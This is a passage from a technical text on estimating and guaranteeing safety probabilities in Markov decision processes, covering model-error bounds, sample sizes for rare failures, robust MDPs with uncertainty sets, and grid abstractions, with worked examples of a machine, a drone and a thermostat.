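Then the safety probability of any policy over $n$ steps is wrong by at most $n\varepsilon$. The proof works backwards, like the safety recursion. Let $V_k$ and $\hat V_k$ be the probabilities of staying safe from step $k$ on under $P$ and $\hat P$. At step $n$ both equal $1_A$, so the error is zero. Now suppose that the error at step $k+1$ is at most $(n-k-1)\varepsilon$ in every state. For a safe state $s$ in which the policy takes action $a$,

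$$V_k(s)-\hat V_k(s)=\sum_{s'}\hat P(s' \mid s,a)\bigl[V_{k+1}(s')-\hat V_{k+1}(s')\bigr]+\sum_{s'}\bigl[P(s' \mid s,a)-\hat P(s' \mid s,a)\bigr]V_{k+1}(s').$$

The first sum is an average of later errors, so its size is at most $(n-k-1)\varepsilon$. The size of the second is at most $\varepsilon$, because $V_{k+1}$ lies between 0 and 1. The total error is therefore at most $(n-k)\varepsilon$, which is $n\varepsilon$ at step 0. In an unsafe state both probabilities are zero, so the error is zero. The bound also holds for the highest achievable safety probability, since changing each of several numbers by at most $c$ changes their maximum by at most $c$. *State-Based Confidence Bounds for Data-Driven Stochastic Reachability Using Hilbert Space Embeddings* (2020) obtains the same linear growth for continuous states, with a one-step error bound that varies by state and so indicates where the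 estimate is poor.

With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 60 steps, the error bound is 0.6, so if the computed safety probability is 0.97, the true one is only guaranteed to be at least 0.37. To guarantee an error of at most 0.001, the analyst needs $\varepsilon\le 0.001/60$, or about 0.000017.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain why adding the errors overstates them. After enough steps, the sum exceeds 1, although no two probabilities can differ by more than 1. They track how much the two distributions overlap instead. Each step preserves at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the overlap, so the error in the safety probability is at most

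$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

This gives 0.453 instead of 0.6 in the example. If a system never fails but its model gives it a failure probability of 0.01 per step, the error is exactly 0.453, so no better bound is possible without further information. The improvement can be larger for discounted rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the highest possible value is 100, the older bound on the error is 99, and Lobel and Parr's is about 50. But guaranteeing an error of at most 0.001 over 60 steps requires practically the same $\varepsilon$ under either bound.

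The actual error is often much smaller than either bound. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) gives a standard formula in which the error in a policy's value is the expected sum of one-step errors along the real system's trajectories. An error in a row therefore contributes only when the policy uses that row. If the true chance of failure during a repair were 0.06 instead of 0.05, the machine's 60-step survival probability from N would be 0.625 instead of 0.673. This error of 0.048 is well below the bound of 0.453 because a repaired machine spends most of its time in N.

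### How much data a rare failure needs

To estimate a single probability to within $\varepsilon$, with a chance of at most $\delta$ of being wrong, Hoeffding's inequality asks for

$$m\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

samples. For $\varepsilon=0.001/60$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is about 6.6 billion. But if the analyst wants only an upper limit on a failure probability, and no failure occurs in any trial, far fewer are enough. If the true probability were $p$, then $m$ trials would all succeed with probability $(1-p)^m$. Setting this to 0.05 gives

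$$m\approx\frac{\ln 20}{p}\approx\frac{3}{p},$$

which is about 180,000 for the same figure.

The first number is 37,000 times the second because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every probability, including one half, where results vary most. At one half, the typical error of a frequency over $m$ trials is about $1/(2\sqrt m)$, so the number of trials needed grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$. The frequency of a rare event varies much less. If a failure has probability 0.000017, 180,000 trials produce about three failures on average, so seeing none would be surprising.

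The smaller number depends on several assumptions. The trials must be independent and have the same failure probability, which hidden differences between units can violate. Someone must notice every failure, and the number of trials must be fixed in advance. The system's failure probability must also be far below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure probability is half the limit, it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 180,000 trials without a failure. For a 90 per cent chance, its failure probability must be about one twenty-eighth of the limit. A test that allows one failure needs about 285,000 trials.

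The 180,000 trials also cover only one state and action. If a policy can use 100 state-action combinations, and all 100 limits must hold together with 95 per cent confidence, each combination needs about 456,000 failure-free trials, or about 46 million in total. If the policy is fixed, testing whole runs takes fewer steps. About 3,000 failure-free runs of 60 steps each, or 180,000 steps in total, put an upper limit of 0.001 on the probability of failing during a run. This test doesn't need a transition measure, but its result applies only to that policy and the starting states tested.

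### States the records never visited

If past operators always kept running a degraded machine instead of repairing it, their records contain no repairs, and more records from the same operators would not add any. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) gives every transition from an untried state-action pair the probability interval from 0 to 1, which is correct but gives a planner no information about what a repair would do.

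An outcome can also be missing from a pair with many records. If an outcome never occurred in 200 repairs, its probability could still be as high as 0.015 at 95 per cent confidence. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the common workaround of assuming that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. With a minimum of 0.02, the probability that a possible outcome would stay unseen in 200 repairs is at most 0.018, but the minimum can't come from the records.

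The obvious remedy for an untried action is to try it, if that is safe enough. Otherwise, the modeller needs a reason to think that other records apply. Schnitzer and colleagues use the example of a Mars rover that receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. The probability that a command arrives depends on the rover's position, through known weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, and on the channels' unknown reliabilities $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. An interval from $l$ to $u$ for one position then becomes a constraint on both reliabilities:

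$$l\le w_1\theta_1+w_2\theta_2\le u.$$

Suppose we estimate from the records that the probability is between 0.90 and 0.95 at a position that uses only the first channel, and between 0.80 and 0.90 at one that uses both channels equally. The second channel's reliability must then lie between $2\times 0.80-0.95=0.65$ and $2\times 0.90-0.90=0.90$. The same range applies to any position that uses only the second channel, even if the rover has never been there.

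Using the shared parameters can make the estimates much tighter. In their smallest rover test, with about 192,000 states and six unknown parameters, the researchers simulated 100,000 runs and used the data to bound the success probability of the policy that is truly best. Pooling only the counts of identical transitions gave an interval from 0 to 0.797, at 99.9 per cent confidence. Using the shared parameters narrowed it to 0.488 to 0.515. The most precise version of the method didn't finish within two hours on this problem, so these figures come from a faster approximation. A cruder approximation, which keeps only a separate range for each parameter, sometimes did worse than ignoring the shared parameters.

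These results depend on the assumed structure. If the weights were wrong, the narrow interval could exclude the true value. The method provides a partial check. If the constraints have no common solution, that is strong evidence that the structure is wrong, because with a correct structure and 99.9 per cent confidence this happens with probability at most 0.001. The check is only partial because the constraints may still have a common solution when the structure is wrong.

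### Drift and reaction

The rover method assumes that the reliabilities stay fixed while the data are collected. Machines wear and repair crews change, so real probabilities often drift. If the failure rate of repairs rose steadily from 0.02 to 0.08 over the 200 recorded repairs, the records would average about 0.05, and more old records would only narrow the interval around an outdated figure. Using only the last 50 repairs reduces this bias but widens the interval. For example, four failures in 50 give an exact interval from 0.022 to 0.192. No window helps if the change comes after the last record, so a model that stays in use for a long time needs continued monitoring or an allowance for future change. Grand-Clément treats transition probabilities that vary over time as a separate class of models.

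People and other systems may also react to the new policy. Performative reinforcement learning models this by making the transition measure a function $P_\pi$ of the policy in use, as in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Records collected under an old policy then come from the wrong measure, however many there are.

A natural response is to collect new data after each change and optimise again, which *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls repeated retraining. This can fail in the guarded warehouse. Suppose the guard has always watched the front door, so thieves try the back. If they kept doing so, watching the back would give a survival probability of 0.9, so the guard moves there. The thieves switch to the front, and the actual probability is 0.7. Using the new records, the guard predicts a probability of 0.95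 for watching the front and returns there, but the thieves switch again and the actual probability is 0.6. The guard keeps changing doors and averages 0.65, below the 0.791 that the random routine from the earlier analysis guarantees.

Retraining can also settle on a bad policy. If a driver always yields at the junction, the others learn always to go, and yielding is then the best response to the recorded behavior. Always going would earn more in the long run if the others learned to yield in response, but the records don't show this. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that earlier work aimed for stable policies of this kind, which are optimal for the conditions they create but not generally the best available.

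### Why an optimised policy looks better than it is

Suppose an operator can choose among ten repair methods, each with a true failure probability of 0.05, and has tried each one 200 times. Their recorded failure rates differ only by luck, but the method with the fewest failures will have about 5.6 on average, a rate of 0.028. An operator who picks this method and reports its recorded rate will therefore understate the risk by almost half on average, even though each method's recorded rate is an unbiased estimate.

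Optimising a policy makes the same kind of selection in every state. If $\hat V^\pi$ is the estimated value of policy $\pi$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max_\pi \hat V^\pi\bigr]\ge\max_\pi\mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat V^\pi\bigr],$$

because the maximum favours policies whose errors happen to be positive. Rarely tried actions make this worse. An action that fails with probability 0.05 shows no failures in five trials 77 per cent of the time, so in the estimated model it looks perfectly safe and beats a well-tested action with the same true risk. The optimised policy then uses the action often, which makes the error count at many steps.

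A bound that covers every row of the transition measure still holds after optimisation, because it applies to all policies at once. If it limits the error in every policy's safety probability to 0.001, the estimate for the chosen policy is also within 0.001 of the truth. Lobel and Parr show that the chosen policy falls short of the best one by at most twice this error, here 0.002, since the estimate may be too low for the best policy and too high for the chosen one. An ordinary confidence interval for the chosen policy alone has no such guarantee if it uses the same data that were used to select the policy. Fresh data remove the bias. In the example with ten repair methods, the failure rate in 200 new trials of the chosen method would average 0.05.

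## Planning when the transition measure is known only to lie in a set

Based on the 200 recorded repairs, the machine's chance of failing during a repair is between about 0.02 and 0.09. A planner can assume that the estimate of 0.05 is close, or look for a policy that does well across the whole range.

A robust MDP keeps the whole range. It has an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ of transition measures in place of a single measure, and the usual aim is to find the policy with the best worst case. Grand-Clément writes the problem as

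$$\sup_{\pi}\ \inf_{P\in\mathcal{P}} R(\pi,P),$$

where $R(\pi,P)$ is the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ when the transition measure is $P$. For a safety requirement, the safety probability takes the place of $R$. Authors often describe the minimum as the choice of an imagined player called nature, who sees the policy and picks the measure that suits it least. The real system need not be hostile for this to make sense, since nature is only a way of talking about a minimum.

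If the method for building the set from data produces one that contains the true measure at least 95 per cent of the time, then at least 95 per cent of the time the chosen policy does no worse in reality than its computed worst case. As with the row-by-row error bounds, this holds even though the same data were also used to choose the policy.

### The worst-case recursion

Suppose that nature may choose each row of the table separately, and let $\mathcal{P}_{sa}$ be the set of rows it may choose for state $s$ and action $a$. The safety recursion then needs only one change, a minimum over these rows:

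$$V_n(s)=1_A(s),\qquad V_k(s)=1_A(s)\,\max_{a}\ \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{sa}}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,V_{k+1}(s').$$

The Bellman equation for discounted reward changes in the same way:

$$v(s)=\max_{a}\ \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{sa}}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\bigr].$$

The right-hand side is still a contraction, so iteration solves the equation as before. Robust MDPs date from the 1970s, but in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026) credit the first efficient ways of computing the minimum to Iyengar (2005) and to Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005).

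The minimum is easiest to compute in an interval MDP, where each transition probability has a lower and an upper bound:

1. Sort the possible next states from worst to best by their value $V_{k+1}$.
2. Give every next state its lower bound.
3. Pour the remaining probability into the worst state until it reaches its upper bound, then into the next worst, and so on until the row adds up to 1.

No other permitted row gives a lower average, because any other row has moved some probability from a worse state to a better one.

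For the machine, suppose that the data support the following intervals.

| State and action | Next state N | Next state D | Next state F | Worst row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, run | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0 | 0.85, 0.15, 0 |
| D, run | 0 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0, 0.75, 0.25 |
| D, repair | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.25 to 0.45 | 0.02 to 0.09 | 0.5, 0.41, 0.09 |

The lower bounds for repair are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.02, which add up to 0.77 and leave 0.23 to distribute. F is the worst state, so it gets the 0.07 it has room for. The other 0.16 goes to D, which ends at 0.41. Nature can't also raise D to its upper bound of 0.45, because the row would then add up to more than 1.

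| Steps to go | From N | From D, repair now | From D, run now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.9865 | 0.8731 | 0.6825 |
| 3 | 0.9695 | 0.8512 | 0.6548 |

Repair is still the safer action at every step, so the intervals don't change the policy. Starting from N, however, they lower the three-step safety probability an analyst can defend from 0.98875 in the nominal model to 0.9695, so the failure probability rises from 1.1 to 3.1 per cent.

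Assigning the spare probability to the best states first gives an upper bound. Reporting both bounds shows how much a safety figure depends on the estimates.

| Horizon in steps | Worst case from N | Nominal model | Best case from N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.970 | 0.989 | 0.998 |
| 100 | 0.155 | 0.514 | 0.88 |

The range is narrow over three steps, but over 100 steps it is so wide that the data hardly constrain the answer. The recursion is still much sharper than the general error bound from the overlap argument. No permitted row differs from its nominal row by more than 0.1 in total variation distance, so the general bound allows an error of $1-0.9^3=0.271$ over three steps, while the actual loss is 0.019.

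### Rectangular sets and what they cost

The recursion assumes that nature can combine any permitted row for one state and action with any permitted row for another. A set with this property is $(s,a)$-rectangular. In an $s$-rectangular set, nature chooses separately for each state, but its choices for different actions in the same state may depend on each other. Every $(s,a)$-rectangular set is also $s$-rectangular. In symbols, the two kinds of set are Cartesian products:

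$$\mathcal{P}=\prod_{s,a}\mathcal{P}_{sa}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathcal{P}=\prod_{s}\mathcal{P}_{s}.$$

If the same unknown parameter appears in the transition rows of two different states, the uncertainty set is generally neither (s,a)-rectangular nor s-rectangular.

Treating such a set as rectangular can understate the worst-case probability of success. Suppose that a drone has to fly north to a customer and then south again on a small battery. A wind that helps on one leg hinders on the other, so suppose also that the drone completes the northward leg with probability $p$ and the southward leg with probability $1-p$, where $p$ depends on the wind and lies between 0.3 and 0.7. It completes the round trip with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at least $0.3\times 0.7=0.21$. A rectangular model allows a different wind on each leg, so its worst case is a headwind in both directions, with probability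 of success $0.3\times 0.3=0.09$. If the wind stays the same over three round trips, the true worst-case probability of completing them all is about 0.0093, whereas the rectangular model gives about 0.0007.

The loss depends on how the shared parameter enters the transition probabilities. If both legs ran north, the probability would be $p^2$, and the worst case would be 0.09 with or without the rectangular assumption. In the machine example, a poor repair crew might make every repair worse at once, and separate intervals would then describe the danger fairly well.

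Making a set rectangular only adds transition measures to it, which can lower the computed worst case but never raise it. A safety value computed from the rectangular set is therefore a valid lower bound, though it may be too low to be useful.

### Randomising and remembering

With an $(s,a)$-rectangular set, some stationary deterministic policy is optimal. The worst-case transition distribution for an action doesn't depend on how often the policy uses that action, so the decision-maker gains nothing by randomizing between actions.

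With an $s$-rectangular set, choosing actions at random can improve the worst case. Suppose the machine can be repaired by method A or B, each with an estimated failure probability of 0.05, and the errors in the two estimates add up to at most 0.05. If the operator always uses A, the whole error may fall on A, so the worst-case failure probability is 0.10. The same is true of B. If the operator tosses a fair coin before each repair, each method is used only half the time, and the worst case falls to 0.075. Randomizing would not help if each estimate could be off by 0.05 independently, since both methods could then fail with probability 0.10.

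As with the guard and the thief, the coin helps only if nature can't see how it lands. Otherwise the worst case would again be 0.10.

Grand-Clément proves that if the rows of a state have $d$ independent unknowns, the decision-maker needs to mix at most $d+1$ actions there. The optimal probabilities can be irrational. In one of his examples, with two states, two actions and simple numerical data, the only optimal stationary policy uses one action with probability $\sqrt{3}-1$, or about 0.732.

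These results for $s$-rectangular sets also require the set to be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. Otherwise a policy that learns can do better than any stationary policy, as in Grand-Clément's example of two actions, only one of which leads to a reward. If nature must fix the rewarding action at the start, a policy that learns from its first try guarantees 4.29 with a discount factor of 0.9, while the best stationary policy guarantees 2.37. If the set also contains the mixtures, nature can make each action succeed half the time. A policy then can't learn anything useful from the results, and no policy can guarantee more than 2.37. For $(s,a)$-rectangular sets, convexity makes no difference.

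### Why general sets are hard

Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for a fixed policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément adapts a proof in which a traveller moves at random among $n$ towns joined by one-way roads. The decision-maker has no choices and earns 1 whenever the traveller is in the home town. Nature sets the probability of taking each road, but the probabilities out of each town must add up to 1, as always, and so must the probabilities into each town.

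Nature wants the traveller to come home as rarely as possible, but the condition on incoming probabilities keeps the average time between visits at $n$ steps or less. Because of discounting, irregular returns are worth more to the decision-maker than regular ones with the same average. The expected reward is therefore at least

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma^{n}},$$

and nature can hold it to this amount only if the traveller always returns after exactly $n$ steps. For that, the roads must allow a tour that visits every town once. Computing the worst case is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether such a tour exists, the same NP-hard problem that arose with deterministic policies under constraints.

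The set in this proof is convex, and a few linear conditions describe it. The difficulty comes from the condition on incoming probabilities, which jointly constrains the rows of different towns.

A second problem is that the best action in a state can depend on where the system might have started. Suppose an unknown $p$ lies between 0 and 1. In state X, the decision-maker earns $1-p$. In state Y, the decision-maker can decline a bet and earn 0, or accept it and earn $2p-1$ on average. If the system starts in Y, declining is best, because the bet could lose 1. If it starts in X or Y with equal probability, declining guarantees only 0, since $p$ could be 1. Accepting the bet half the time gives an expected reward of 1/4 whatever $p$ is, because a higher $p$ lowers the reward in X and raises the expected reward in Y by the same amount. This is a simplified form of an example by Grand-Clément.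 No single policy is optimal for every starting distribution, so an ordinary backward recursion can't find the best one.

Grand-Clément proves that the worst-case recursion gives the right answer for every choice of rewards, starting distribution and discount factor only if the set's convex hull is $s$-rectangular.

An analyst also cannot always find the worst case by trying the extreme values of each parameter. Suppose the drone tosses a coin to choose between two northward legs and two southward legs. It succeeds with probability 0.29 when $p$ is 0.3 or 0.7, but only 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5.

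### Whether nature chooses once or at every step

An unknown probability may stay fixed throughout a run or change from step to step. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) calls these static and dynamic uncertainty. The worst-case recursion lets nature choose the probability again at every step.

For discounted reward over an infinite horizon with a convex $s$-rectangular set, the worst case is the same whether nature must keep one transition measure or may change it over time. Once the decision-maker has fixed a stationary policy, nature faces an MDP whose actions are the permitted rows, and a stationary choice is optimal in that MDP.

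Over a finite horizon, letting the transition probabilities change between steps can lower the worst-case probability of success. Suppose that a closed parachute opens at each step with an unknown probability $p$ between 0.3 and 0.7, and that it must open at the second step and not the first. If $p$ is the same at both steps, the probability of success is $(1-p)p$, which is at least 0.21. If $p$ can be 0.7 at the first step and 0.3 at the second, the probability of success can fall to 0.09. Only one row of the transition matrix is uncertain, so the set is rectangular and the drop comes entirely from letting that row change over time.

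For the machine, the worst rows are the same at every step, so the worst case is 0.9695 whether the transition probabilities are fixed or change during a run. In general, when the probabilities are unknown but fixed, the recursion gives a safe but possibly pessimistic figure. A figure that assumes fixed probabilities may be too optimistic if wear or weather changes them during a run.

### Sets between rectangular and general

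Researchers have looked for sets that capture some of the connections between states while keeping the problem tractable. One such set, which Grand-Clément lists as "Lightning-Does-not-Strike-Twice", limits how many rows can depart from the nominal model. If only one row of the machine's table can change, the worst case is a change to the repair row, which gives a three-step safety probability from N of 0.979. This is between 0.989 with no changes and 0.970 with all rows at their worst. The planner can handle such a limit by recording in the state how many departures remain.

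Mannor and colleagues generalised this in 2016 to $k$-rectangular sets, where nature's choices in some states can affect its options in the others in only $k$ possible ways. The planner can again enlarge the state to track which of these applies.

Factor models instead treat each row as a weighted average of the same few unknown distributions, with known weights. Nature chooses each of these distributions from a separate set. The Mars rover example fits this model because the transitions at every position depend on the same two unknown satellite-channel reliabilities, in known proportions. Ho and colleagues also mention sets that limit averages over whole trajectories, such as how often certain features of the state and action occur.

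All of these need an argument for why the errors are connected in the assumed way. If two rows could be wrong, a value computed by allowing for an error in only one is no longer a lower bound.

### Nature as an opponent

A robust MDP with an $(s,a)$-rectangular set is equivalent to a two-player game in which the decision-maker chooses an action, nature sees it and chooses a row, and chance then picks the next state. If the permitted rows form a polytope, nature needs only its corners, because mixing corners at random produces every other row. The rows allowed by the machine's repair intervals form a hexagon, so nature has six moves when the decision-maker chooses repair. With an $s$-rectangular set, nature chooses at the same time as the decision-maker, as in Shapley's game, so the best policy may have to be random.

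Translating a model into a game isn't always a good way to solve it. Suppose a row has 20 possible next states, each with an estimated probability of 0.05 and the same small margin of error. Forty bounds describe the set, but it has 184,756 corners. The pouring algorithm only has to sort 20 numbers, without listing the corners.

Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, asks whether some policy has a worst-case discounted value above a given threshold when linear inequalities describe the set, as they usually do in practice. For $(s,a)$-rectangular sets the problem is in NP, because linear programming can compute the worst case of a proposed deterministic policy in polynomial time. If the discount factor is fixed, policy iteration finds an optimal policy in polynomial time. For $s$-rectangular sets, Pérez shows only that the problem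 is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

Pérez shows that a polynomial-time algorithm for the threshold problem, with the discount factor as part of the input, would also solve parity games in polynomial time. In these games, two players move a token around a network forever, and the winner depends on which numbers the token passes infinitely often. Whether they can be solved in polynomial time is a long-standing open question. Linear programming solves the same threshold problem for ordinary MDPs in polynomial time, so uncertainty about the transition measure seems to make planning harder even in the convenient rectangular case.

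In practice, the speed of each step matters more. Ho and colleagues developed faster algorithms for $s$-rectangular sets in which all the actions in a state share one error budget. One can guess a value $\theta$ and compute how much of the budget nature needs to push every action's value down to $\theta$, instead of searching over randomized policies. The amount needed for each action comes from a small, separate problem. If the total is within the budget, the worst-case value is at most $\theta$; otherwise it is higher. Bisection on $\theta$ therefore finds the worst-case value quickly.

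With the two repair methods, raising each failure probability by 0.025, from 0.05 to 0.075, uses the entire budget of 0.05 and gives the same worst case as the coin. Ho and colleagues report that their algorithms are several orders of magnitude faster than leading commercial solvers, and often slower than solving an ordinary MDP by only a logarithmic factor. They tested the algorithms on synthetic problems and standard benchmarks, so the speedup may differ on other kinds of model.

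### Several players and hidden states

A system can have both an uncertain transition measure and multiple agents. He and Parker study stochastic games in which the players choose at the same time and the transition probabilities are known only to lie in intervals. If two players have opposed aims and the analyst wants a guarantee for one of them, nature is assumed to choose the probabilities that favor the other, so the problem becomes an ordinary two-player game. In tests on large benchmarks, their software took about as long as it did without the intervals.

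The method requires every transition either to be impossible or to have a probability with a lower bound above zero. This excludes the case where we can't tell from the data whether a failure is rare or impossible, a distinction that greatly affected the probability of staying safe forever.

When each player has its own objective, it is less clear which objective to give nature. He and Parker let nature minimise the players' total reward. They also define a robust equilibrium as a set of strategies from which no player would gain by deviating under any measure in the set. Such an equilibrium may not exist, even if there is an ordinary equilibrium for each measure separately. For example, if a single driver chooses between two roads, each clear with an unknown probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the better road depends on those probabilities, so no choice is best under every measure.

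Hidden states make the problem much harder. Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026) prove in *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* that robust POMDPs with $(s,a)$-rectangular polytopes are equivalent to partially observable stochastic games. They translate each model into the other in polynomial time, so results for one carry over to the other. In their model, nature may change the transition measure at every step.

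| Question about staying safe forever | State fully observed | State partly hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Can the decision-maker make failure impossible? | Linear time | Exponential time in the worst case |
| Can it guarantee safety with at least a given probability? | In NP and coNP | Undecidable |

"In NP and coNP" means that a computer can check a proof of either answer in polynomial time. "Undecidable" means that no algorithm answers the question correctly for every model. The question is decidable over a fixed number of steps because there are only finitely many histories to consider, but answering it often takes a lot of computation.

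### A prior or a set of priors

An analyst willing to assign probabilities to the measures in the uncertainty set can use them as a Bayesian prior and maximise the average result. The unknown measure then becomes a hidden part of the state, so the problem is a POMDP, and a policy can do better by learning about the measure.

The average can also hide a bad possibility. A safety probability of 0.99 could mean 0.99 under every plausible measure, or 0.909 under one measure that has a 10 per cent chance of being the true one and 0.999 under all the others. If the same measure governs a whole fleet of machines, there is a 10 per cent chance that every machine in the fleet has a safety probability of only 0.909.

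Distributionally robust MDPs fall between the Bayesian and worst-case approaches. Ho and colleagues describe them as models in which the transition probabilities are random, with a distribution that is only partly known. The planner chooses the policy with the best average under the worst distribution in a set. This is the Bayesian method when the set contains a single distribution, and the ordinary worst-case method when it contains every distribution over the uncertainty set, since a distribution can then put all its weight on the worst measure.

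If the mean of $p$ is 0.5, the average of $p(1-p)$ for the drone's round trip is 0.25 minus the variance of $p$. The assumptions then compare as follows.

| What the analyst assumes about $p$ | Probability of a round trip |
|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Every value from 0.3 to 0.7 equally likely | 0.237 |
| Mean 0.5, standard deviation at most 0.15, otherwise unknown | at least 0.2275 |
| Anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, the same for both legs | at least 0.21 |
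| Anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, chosen separately for each leg | at least 0.09 |

Most of the decrease comes in the last row. Dropping the prior entirely accounts for less than 0.03, and ignoring the connection between the legs accounts for another 0.12.

### The charge of excessive caution

Critics often object that robust planning treats nature as an adversary. In *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) give the example of a drone in uncertain wind. The wind doesn't depend on the drone's policy, so preparing only for the worst wind may be too conservative. They also note that several policies can achieve the same optimal worst-case performance but perform very differently under other transition measures in the set.

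In one example with two states, the decision-maker earns 1 per step in the second state and has to reach it from the first. One action succeeds with probability $\xi$ and the other with probability $2\xi$, where $\xi$ lies between 0 and 0.5. In the worst case, $\xi$ is 0 and every policy earns nothing because neither action ever succeeds. A robust planner is therefore indifferent between the actions, though the second action is better for every other value of $\xi$. With a discount factor of 0.9 and $\xi=0.25$, always using the second action earns 4.5 and always using the first earns 2.9.

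The remedy is to add a second criterion. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well under every measure in the set and better under at least one. A policy is best-effort if no other policy dominates it. The paper proves that for $s$-rectangular sets there is always a policy that is both best-effort and optimal in the worst case, and gives an algorithm that finds one with little more computation than the ordinary recursion. Adding the criterion does not worsen the worst case, so there is no reason to leave it out. But it only breaks ties between policies that are optimal in the worst case. If there is only one such policy, the planner must choose it, even if another policy does slightly worse in the worst case and far better under every other measure.

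A defender of robust planning can reply that the worst case supports a guarantee, which holds whether or not the wind is adversarial. If the analyst knows only that $p$ lies between 0.3 and 0.7, then 0.21 is the highest success probability they can promise for the round trip. Much of the caution that people object to also comes from how the set is described rather than from minimizing over it. The figure of 0.09 is too low because the model lets the wind differ between the two legs, and requiring both legs to have the same wind corrects it without a prior.

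Worst-case analysis works better for checking a policy than for choosing one. An analyst who relies on a pessimistic estimate may delay a system that was safe enough, but won't approve one that was unsafe. A planner who relies on one can make worse decisions. Suppose that, after a handful of trials, a new repair method has a failure probability between 0 and 0.10, with 0.03 the most likely value, while the old method's is between 0.02 and 0.09. The robust policy always uses the old method because its worst case is slightly better, so it never collects the data that would narrow the new method's range. A planner can avoid this by testing the new method under supervision, where a failure does little harm, and then solving the robust problem again with the narrower interval.

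## Checking a computed safety figure

With intervals in place of exact probabilities, the machine's worst-case chance of surviving three steps was 0.9695. A figure like this can be wrong because the computer solved the model inaccurately, the model describes the real system badly, or the requirement specifies a different event from the one people care about. An analyst can find numerical errors by checking the computation alone, but needs observations of the real system to find errors in the model. To find errors in the requirement, the analyst has to compare it with the accidents people want to prevent.

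### Grids and what they cost

The machine has three states, so its recursion is exact up to rounding. For continuous states, the analyst usually divides the safe set into a grid of cells, picks one point in each cell, computes the probability of moving from that point into every cell, and runs the safety recursion on the resulting finite MDP. Every state in a cell gets the value of its chosen point.

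The result is wrong to the extent that states in the same cell behave differently. Suppose the density of the next state changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between starting states:

$$|k(s' \mid s,a)-k(s' \mid \tilde s,a)|\le L\,\|s-\tilde s\|.$$

If every state is within $\delta$ of its cell's chosen point, and the safe set has volume $\lambda(A)$, the grid misstates the probability of moving into any part of the safe set by at most $L\lambda(A)\delta$. These one-step errors add up over the horizon just as estimation errors do, so after $n$ steps the safety probability is wrong by at most

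$$n\,L\,\lambda(A)\,\delta.$$

The error bound can often be tightened for a particular model. In the thermostat example, two rooms that differ by 1°F now will differ by 0.9°F on average a minute later, and shifting a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 by a small amount $m$ changes the probability of any set by at most $0.4m$. Even so, guaranteeing an error below 0.01 over one hour requires cells about 0.0009°F wide, or roughly 10,800 cells between 70 and 80°F. Modeling two rooms together with cells of the same width requires over 100 million. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables, so even 100 cells per variable means $10^8$ cells for four variables and $10^{14}$ for seven.

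The actual error is usually far below the bound, so many analysts just halve the grid spacing and see whether the answer changes. This check is sensible, but it doesn't prove that the answer is accurate, because both grids can miss a narrow dangerous region.

### Turning grid error into bounds

Interval abstraction builds the grid error into the model. For each cell and action, the analyst computes the lowest and highest probability of moving into every other cell, over all starting points in the cell. These ranges define an interval MDP. The pouring algorithm then computes lower and upper bounds on the safety probability, and each cell's bounds hold for every state in that cell.

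If a heated room starts in a grid cell spanning 74.5 to 75.5°F, its probability of exceeding 80°F a minute later ranges from 0.029 at the cold end of the cell to 0.159 at the warm end. Halving the cell's width, still centered on 75°F, narrows the range to between 0.047 and 0.110. If the final bounds are far apart, the grid is too coarse, which the analyst can see without knowing the true probability.

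The bounds can be loose because they allow for a different point in the cell at every step, including sequences of points that no trajectory could follow. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) tightens them by also using clusters of cells, and notes that the growing number of states reduces accuracy as well as speed.

In *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026) exploit noise that acts independently on each variable. The probability of landing in a grid cell is then the product of one probability per variable. With 20 grid intervals in each of four variables, a row of the ordinary transition table has 160,000 entries, while the factored version has 80. Their method needed up to 23 times less memory than an ordinary interval MDP and raised the guaranteed probability by up to 25 percentage points. It works from recorded transitions, so its bounds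 include sampling error. But the user must know in advance how sharply the dynamics can vary. If the noise in two variables is correlated, both the product and the guarantee are wrong.

### Bounding the risk without a grid

A barrier function avoids the grid altogether. The version described earlier required the function's expected value never to rise. Over a fixed horizon, it is enough to limit the rise. Let $B$ be a nonnegative function of the state that is at most $\gamma$ at the start (here $\gamma$ is not a discount factor) and at least $\lambda$ in every unsafe state, and let its expected value rise by at most $c$ per step. Its expected value after $n$ steps is then at most $\gamma+cn$. A nonnegative quantity with a small mean is rarely large, which gives

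$$\Pr(\text{failure within } n \text{ steps})\le\frac{\gamma+cn}{\lambda}.$$

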